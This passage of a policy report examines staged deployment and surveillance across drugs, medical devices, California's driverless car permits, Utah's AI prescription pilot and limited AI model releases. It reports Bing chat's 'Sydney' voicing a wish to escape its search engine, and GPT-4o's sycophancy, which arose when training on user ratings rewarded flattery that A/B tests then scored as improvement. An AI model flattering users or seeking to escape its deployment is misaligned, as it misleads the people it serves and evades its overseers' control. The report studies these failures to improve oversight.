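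Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation in February 2021. On 13 April, US regulators recommended a pause. By then about 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, and six of them, all women, had developed blood clots in the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Doctors recognised the combination quickly because it is very unusual and because European regulators had recently linked a similar condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine.

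The pause lasted ten days. By then, regulators had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million people, and allowed vaccination to resume with a warning. At that rate, a first stage would have needed about 1.6 million people for a 95% chance of including at least one case. No ordinary trial is that large, and during a pandemic a long stage of that size would have caused deaths by delaying vaccination.

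Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, caused a far more common injury, heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In March 2000, a trial showed that patients taking it had four to five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. The FDA added information about heart risks to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found 1.5 serious heart or circulatory events per 100 patients a year with the drug and about 0.8 without it. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

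Individual doctors could hardly have noticed this difference, because many patients were at an age when heart attacks are common. A trial would have needed about 3,400 patients in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a tiny fraction of the people who took Vioxx, but ordinary sales did not provide a randomly assigned comparison group.

### What the cases show about speed

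The date of the first injury is often unknown, so for every product except natalizumab, the table measures the detection lag from approval or launch. This gives an upper limit on the lag.

| Product | Exposure when the harm was recognised | Detection lag | What found it | What followed | Catch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gefitinib in Japan | Fewer than 18,000 patients | Up to 3 months | Doctors' reports during six-month vigilance | Urgent warning | No, found late |
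| Natalizumab | About 3,000 trial participants and several thousand other patients | About 19 months | Follow-up of trial participants | Suspension, then return with a registry | No, found late |
| ASR hip | About 93,000 patients by the recall | Up to 4 years to the first registry warning, 7 to the recall | National registries | Worldwide recall | No, found late |
| RotaShield | About 1.5 million doses | Up to 11 months | Spontaneous reports, then medical records | Halt and withdrawal | No, found late |
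| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | About 6.8 million doses | Up to 7 weeks | Spontaneous reports | Ten-day pause and a warning | No, found late |
| Vioxx | Over 80 million patients by the withdrawal | Up to 10 months to the first trial warning, 5 years to the withdrawal | Randomised trials | Withdrawal | No, found late |

None of these harms could count as caught in a limited stage after launch, because no product had such a stage once it was on sale. The harms found fastest were rare injuries that soon became apparent. Close monitoring of a limited group could have led to action on these before many people were exposed, if the group was large enough to include someone with the injury. Detecting the harms from the ASR hip and Vioxx required long follow-up or a control group, so surveillance of a short first stage would probably have missed them.

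These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often surveillance works. Problems that doctors spot within a month and solve with a new label rarely become famous, and neither do problems that nobody finds. Systematic counts, such as Downing and colleagues' study, are a better guide. Another, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took a later safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This count includes ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so it doesn't prove that cancer drugs are more dangerous or that regulators have become quicker.

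The Japanese figures come closest to measuring what a period of extra monitoring adds. The monitoring led to changes in safety information for about 15% of the drugs in the six-month scheme and 16% of the re-examined drugs under all-case surveillance (14 of 87). These changes usually didn't affect who could receive the drugs. No count measures the share of all harms that surveillance catches.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

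AI medical devices already have a surveillance record. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology. Many read scans or flag possible disease. Nearly all the devices reached the market through the *510(k)* procedure, in which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to test it on patients first.

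Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. About 43% of the recalls (79 of 182) took place within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

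Some devices had several recalls, so this figure doesn't mean that 43% of the faulty devices were recalled within a year. By the paper's estimates, 3.4% of all devices were recalled at least once within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two in five of the first recalls in those five years came in the first year. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. This could hide many faults, since a company can often correct an AI system with an update.

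After the researchers adjusted for other differences, devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Larger companies may also have more customers to find faults and more staff to handle recalls.

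A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found longer delays. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, about 15 months, and a quarter of the recalls took at least three years.

Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier warnings in the FDA's database of injury and malfunction reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no reports or notices. Searches by company and device name can miss records, but a regulator that relied on these sources might have had no warning of about half the recalls.

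Among the recalled devices that had reports, the most common problems were with use, meaning that staff had used the device in a way or situation its maker had not expected. A test on stored scans can easily miss these problems, which can then appear in a working hospital. This supports a limited stage, but only if the first hospitals differ enough from one another to reveal such problems.

Both papers propose something close to staging. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming evidence. Ren and colleagues see a case for controlled introduction with extra monitoring if devices with weaker evidence prove more prone to recall. In their data, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, which gives some support to this idea, though the difference was less certain after adjustment. A one-year stage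 would cover the period in which about two in five of the first recalls occurred. But if fewer hospitals used the devices, the same faults would take longer to surface unless someone checked a larger share of the devices' results.

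## Permits that already stage AI: driverless cars and automated prescribing

Since 2018, companies that want to run driverless cars in California have needed a series of permits, each allowing wider use than the one before. Utah began a similar arrangement in January 2026 for an AI system that renews prescriptions. In both cases, a company that skips a stage risks losing its permission to operate, so the staging is mandatory.

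### California's ladder of permits

Two state agencies issue the permits for driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

The California DMV's current rules date from 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes two phases of testing, first with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the rules allow for the first time. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds a requirement for companies that want to expand.

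| Step | Who controls the car | What an ordinary car must complete first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | The AI, with a trained person ready to take over | Tests under controlled conditions |
| Driverless testing | The AI | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | The AI | 50,000 driverless test miles |
| Expansion to new areas or conditions | The AI | 25,000 more test miles, with or without a safety driver |

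Companies may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them, according to draft testing rules the California DMV (2026) issued in January.

Besides counting miles, the DMV requires companies to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV will judge the substance of each safety case and may consult outside experts, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion at each stage.

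The California Public Utilities Commission has its own steps, set out in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A company can run a pilot service without fares, then apply to charge for rides. To charge for driverless rides, it needs a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan must cover matters such as how passengers can reach the company during a ride and what the company will do if someone threatens them.

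The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it suspends or restricts a deployment permit. It can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall. The company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime. The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates, which makes it easier to respond to a fault without shutting down the whole service.

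The rules were in force by August 2026, when Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued a few days earlier to have the rules repealed.

Testing to the mileage thresholds can reveal a car that drives badly every day, but not one with a rare and deadly fault. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death every 80 million miles. The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case before deployment and from the first deployed cars afterwards.

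### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in 2022, at night in part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its crews' way.

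A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency, injuring the car's passenger. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

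Cruise met regulators the following day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection may have stopped some officials from seeing the video. The DMV said it saw only the footage up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

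On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California. Two days later, it paused driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

The penalties came later:

- The commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information.
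- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging.
- Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving a false report to federal investigators.

These fines total about $2.1 million, which is small next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

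The obstruction of fire crews was *found late*, during the limited night-time service. The fire department noticed it and told the commission, which expanded the service anyway. The DMV cut the fleet eight days after that vote. The limited service had revealed the problem before the expansion, but the city had no power to stop the expansion, and the commission did not use its power to do so.

The dragging counts as a failure that staged deployment caught, because the August cap had created a new limited stage, the car's recordings revealed what happened, and the finding ended Cruise's expansion. But Cruise did not report the dragging honestly, which allowed its driverless cars to stay on the road for another 22 days. The delay might have been longer if another agency had not known about the dragging. This is a good reason to let regulators obtain recordings directly instead of relying on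 a company's description of them.

More testing would probably not have exposed the fault. Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which would put the chance of seeing one in 50,000 test miles at 0.5% at most. Even over the roughly 5 million driverless miles Cruise had completed by then, the chance was between 5% and 39%. The fleet cap limited how many cars had the fault while regulators worked out what had happened, but it did little to make the fault easier to find.

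### How Waymo expanded

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone further up the same ladder. The commission's letter lists the approvals for its fare-paying driverless service:

| DMV approval | Commission approval | What Waymo could add |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
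| 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | San José and other parts of the Peninsula |
| 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle |

Before the last expansion, Waymo was providing more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

The last approval shows how evidence that emerges between two gates can go without a full review at either. In December 2025, a month after the DMV had approved the larger area, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled in the streets. San Diego's public transport operator cited this in a protest to the commission, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trams. Commission staff rejected the protest because the DMV is responsible for safe driving and the commission had already settled the policy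 questions. They did ask Waymo for more information about protecting people during disruptions, and approved the expansion after receiving it. But neither agency had to decide afresh whether the power cut should limit where the cars could drive.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published better safety evidence than Cruise did. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. At intersections, Waymo had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that caused injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an air bag (76% to 98%). Its crash rate was also lower for all crash types combined.

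The researchers' employer had an interest in the outcome, but their crash data came from reports that federal rules require. Human crash figures are less certain because drivers do not report every crash, though this matters less for crashes that set off air bags. A record this good is also a reason not to hold the cars back too long, since a delay could leave more people riding with human drivers.

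The comparison covers driving up to January 2025, before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so it provides little evidence of how safely the cars handle freeways. A specific fault can also go unnoticed when the average crash rate is low, especially if the fault has not yet caused a crash.

Waymo's recalls show faults emerging as its fleet grew and its cars encountered more kinds of situations. In February 2024 it recalled 444 cars because their software could misjudge the path of a vehicle under tow. It recalled 672 cars that June after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 because they could hit gates and chains.

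A more serious problem appeared in September 2025, when a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. US drivers normally have to wait while children get on or off. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded 19 similar violations between August and November. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but Austin's school district reported that violations continued after the update.

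Outsiders exposed the school bus fault only after Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles. A small first stage could easily have missed it, because a few cars in a few neighbourhoods seldom meet a school bus with its stop sign out. Total mileage was a poor measure of exposure to this situation. A better requirement for moving to the next stage might have been for Waymo to show, on a test track and then on real school routes, that its cars could handle stopped school buses.

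In 2026, Waymo also recalled vehicles that might slow down at a flooded road but fail to stop. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* traces the recall to an empty car that drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April.

### The freeway restriction

The next recall, Waymo's sixth according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the company's response in unusual detail.

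On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the incidents the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

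Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Freeway service began to return on 25 June.

The fix did not last. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV cited both incidents when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

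Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. It continued to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In effect, Waymo returned to the first stage for freeways while its service on ordinary streets continued. Waymo said the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries.

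This case also counts as found late. Waymo noticed the problem within days of the first incident, but access widened in August, before the company had fixed it reliably. Waymo had twice restricted its own cars without waiting for a DMV order, so companies do sometimes act voluntarily, but they can also sincerely believe they have fixed a fault and be wrong. Requiring a new round of freeway tests with safety drivers after the June update might have revealed that the fault remained before passengers returned.

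### Fleet limits and crash reports elsewhere

Other governments limit driverless cars by number, place or speed. US federal law allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles that do not meet its safety standards, such as cars without steering wheels, but normally limits each maker to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Waymo's early cars kept their ordinary controls and met the standards, so this cap did not restrict them. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the cap in steps to 100,000, but it never became law. A House bill in 2026 proposed a cap of 90,000. A cap that rises on set dates, like a phase-in, does so regardless of how safely the first vehicles perform.

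The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allowed makers to produce up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. China took a narrower approach in December 2025, when it conditionally approved two models that can drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Changan's model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in heavy traffic on certain roads in Chongqing, and the model from BAIC's Arcfox brand could do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. In this first stage, only designated operators could use them.

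Much of the US evidence comes from a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, with short deadlines for the most serious. Before the order, researchers relied much more on companies' voluntary disclosures. But under the order, companies may not have to report a car that passes a school bus or enters a construction zone without hitting anything.

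California's new rules fill part of this gap. Companies must report every quarter how far their cars have driven and how often they have become stuck in traffic. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. If NHTSA cancels its order, companies will still have to send California the same crash reports. A law for AI models would similarly need to make companies report dangerous behaviour before it injures anyone, as well as total use, so that regulators could calculate a rate.

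### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI participate legally in decisions about renewals. The agreement is a regulatory sandbox that lets Doctronic do something ordinary state rules might prohibit. It also stages deployment, because the AI must work under close supervision before it can act alone.

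A patient tells a chatbot about their symptoms, other medicines and any changes in their health. The AI then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting a new treatment, changing an existing one or renewing controlled drugs. About 190 common medicines are eligible, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

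The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician must approve each renewal before a pharmacy receives it. In the second, the AI can issue renewals itself and physicians check some or all of them afterwards. The third relies on random checks.

Published accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also gives 250 prescriptions per drug class. But Healthesystems and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describe a single group of 250 patients. Healthesystems adds that, for the next 1,000 patients, physicians will review every decision afterwards, whereas Fortune describes a 10% sample.

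If the first phase covers 250 renewals in each class, a class with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of up to 1.2%, by the rule of three. If it covers only 250 patients in total, there would be little more than one patient per eligible medicine on average. A group that small could reveal a common fault in the chatbot's questions, but would be unlikely to reveal a dangerous mistake with one particular drug.

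### The pilot's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

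The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered the remaining 31%, or about 9% of all requests, too cautious.

The 97% figure means that neither physician supported about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended. Physicians could stop those renewals in the first phase, but in the second, a pharmacy could fill the prescription before anyone reviewed it. Not every disagreement would injure a patient, and the physicians may sometimes have been wrong. Still, the results show why reviewing a renewal before the patient gets the medicine protects people better than reviewing it afterward.

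Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgements, and the sample was small, so Utah's AI office has started an independent review. The physicians also based their judgements on the information the AI had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about an important symptom, both the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. Checking some patients' full medical records, or contacting them a few weeks later, would be a stronger test.

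After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and none of the reported cases rated above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office said safeguards would prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

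In April, the medical board that licenses Utah's physicians called for an immediate suspension of the pilot and complained that the state had not consulted it before the pilot began. The Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that a renewal is an occasion to check side effects, interactions and whether the dose is still right, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal. The state later set up a working group with the board.

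The published reports describe no serious harm that stopped or changed the pilot's expansion, so nothing in the pilot yet counts as catching a failure early. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, seven months after it began. This could reflect caution, or it could mean that too few patients had used the system to complete the phase.

Doctronic has said it could adjust the AI to approve more renewals, because physicians found some of its referrals too cautious. That could help patients who need a routine renewal, but it would make the first phase's results less relevant to the version used in the second. Utah could require physicians to approve a new batch of renewals after any such change, with enough cases for each type of drug.

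Random checks in the later phases would need many more renewals to find a rare error. Suppose 1 renewal in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake and physicians review 10% of cases. Even if they recognise every mistake they see, the system would have to issue about 30,000 renewals, including about 30 with dangerous mistakes, before they had a 95% chance of finding one. Reviewing every renewal for the riskiest drugs, and a smaller share of the others, would find the most dangerous errors sooner.

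## Limited releases chosen by AI companies

Driverless car companies in California need official permission to expand, but developers of general-purpose AI models have usually decided for themselves who gets access first and when everyone else can follow. Of the six limited releases below, only Bing chat's clearly led to a failure being caught early.

| Release | First users | Time before wider access | Result |
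|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Anyone, but only the smallest of four versions | Nine months to the largest version | No harm found |
| Bing chat (2023) | Selected people in over 169 countries | About three months | Catch |
| AI Overviews (2023–24) | Volunteers and a share of search traffic | About a year | Found late |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | A small number of ChatGPT users | Unknown | Found late |
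| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No general release planned at launch | No known catch |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | Selected security teams | 13 days | No known catch |

### GPT-2's four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps between releases gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

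This staging was unusual because anyone could download each version and only the model's ability was limited. The full model, however, went first to four research organisations, which studied it before the public could use it.

OpenAI relied on these partners' research and watched for misuse of the published versions. In August, it said that evidence from either source could still change its plan to release the full model. The partners reported some worrying results. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed, in tests with four ideologies, that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the version before that. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to go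 ahead.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence of safety, because the company could not see what people did with their downloaded copies. To detect misuse, it would have had to recognise GPT-2's writing wherever it appeared, and its best detector identified about 95% of the full model's text. If 100 of 10,000 articles came from GPT-2, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 articles by GPT-2 and 495 by people. OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

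No finding stopped or changed GPT-2's release, so it is not an example of staged deployment catching a failure early. Holding back the full version for longer might not have achieved much. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway to give later developers an example of a full staged release.

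Some developers did follow the example. The Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its language model, Grover. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual approach but wondered whether it had deserved so much fanfare. Other attempts failed quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

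### Bing chat's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The company opened the chatbot to selected people in more than 169 countries and monitored their ratings, comments and usage.

A week into the release, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that users had given 71% of the AI's answers a thumbs up. It also reported that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It expected most people never to see this.

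The next day, the *New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape from the search engine and declared its love for the reporter, Kevin Roose. A day later, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. About 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages.

This narrowly counts as a catch. Microsoft had identified the problem through its own monitoring before the newspaper story, and shortened conversations before opening the chatbot to everyone. The story probably made the company act faster. When it widened access in May, Microsoft (2023) called the preview critical to its ability to expand.

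Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. That is doubtful, since a paid tester can hold a long conversation as easily as a customer can. But a limited stage was an easy way to find the problem without knowing what to look for. If 1% of conversations have 50 or more messages, a stage with only 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one that long.

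Microsoft could also have acted sooner. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the company had been testing an earlier chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. In November 2022, 11 weeks before the Bing preview, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the messages were real, but they closely resemble the later ones from the Bing preview.

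If the complaint was genuine, the Indian test had exposed the behaviour, but the harm was found late and Microsoft widened access without fixing it. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the complaint, observed that the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed to have no idea what was going on. A complaints channel is of little use if the people who read the complaints do not know about the product or cannot reach its developers.

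### AI Overviews after a year of testing

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results. Google tested them for a year with people who opted in, then launched them for everyone in the United States in May 2024. According to Google's document *AI Overviews*, the company had also hired people to attack the system, checked its answers to typical searches and tried it on a share of real search traffic.

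Within two weeks of the launch, users were sharing absurd answers on social media. One recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another suggested adding petrol to spaghetti. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the system was advising people to eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

Google explained that, before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. Few serious web pages discuss the question, but a geological software company had republished the satirical article, and the system treated it as a reliable source. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum. Google then made more than a dozen changes, such as using less satire and fewer forum posts, and no longer showing AI answers to nonsensical questions.

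The public found these failures only after everyone in the country had access. Trying the system on ordinary search traffic should have avoided the problem of unrepresentative volunteers, but ordinary users rarely asked such strange questions until the launch made finding bad answers a game. Google noticed new searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Criminals might similarly wait for a full release before attacking a model.

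The company also said that many of the most alarming screenshots were fake, and that its answers broke its content policies for fewer than 1 in 7 million unique searches. By the rule of three, a test would need about 21 million different searches for a 95% chance of including at least one violation at that rate. However, the company's figure leaves out answers that were wrong without breaking a policy, so it is a poor measure of how often people received bad advice.

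### Why OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT celebrated the feeling of hunger.

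OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of checks:

1. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality. The results generally looked good.
2. Experienced staff talked to the model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy.
3. Safety tests looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and for bad answers about subjects such as suicide.
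4. In an *A/B test*, a small number of users received the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a limited stage, and OpenAI's decision about what to do next was a gate. OpenAI had to weigh good measurements against a few experts' unease, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

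#### How user ratings misled the company

OpenAI refines its models through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a question, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

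People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to flatter. In the A/B test, OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings, so a more flattering version could appear to be an improvement.

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to put their savings into a bad business idea. A candid model warns them against it, and 600 give the answer a thumbs up. A flattering model encourages them, and 750 do. The flattering model wins the comparison by 15 percentage points, although more of its users may have lost their money a year later. A test with 100,000 people would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't make the ratings a better guide to what helps people.

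Li and colleagues' risk-budget algorithm would have had the same weakness if OpenAI had used ratings to score each user's outcome. It would have counted flattery as a benefit and expanded the release faster.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines barred the model from flattering users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted those guidelines. OpenAI could have run a simple test by asking the model to assess the same bad plan twice, once for a user who loved it and once for a user who doubted it, and checking whether the assessment changed.

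The harm counts as found late, because OpenAI acted only after everyone had the update. A law that only required a small first stage would not have prevented this, since OpenAI already had one. A slower rollout after the A/B test might have helped. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, but about one day to release the update to all its users. If it had stopped at 1% of users for those three days, around 5 million weekly users would have been exposed instead of 500 million. But it might also have received fewer complaints and taken longer to notice the problem.

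Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A mandate covering only new models would not have applied to that update, just as a rule covering only "code" would not have applied to CrowdStrike's faulty update.

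### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

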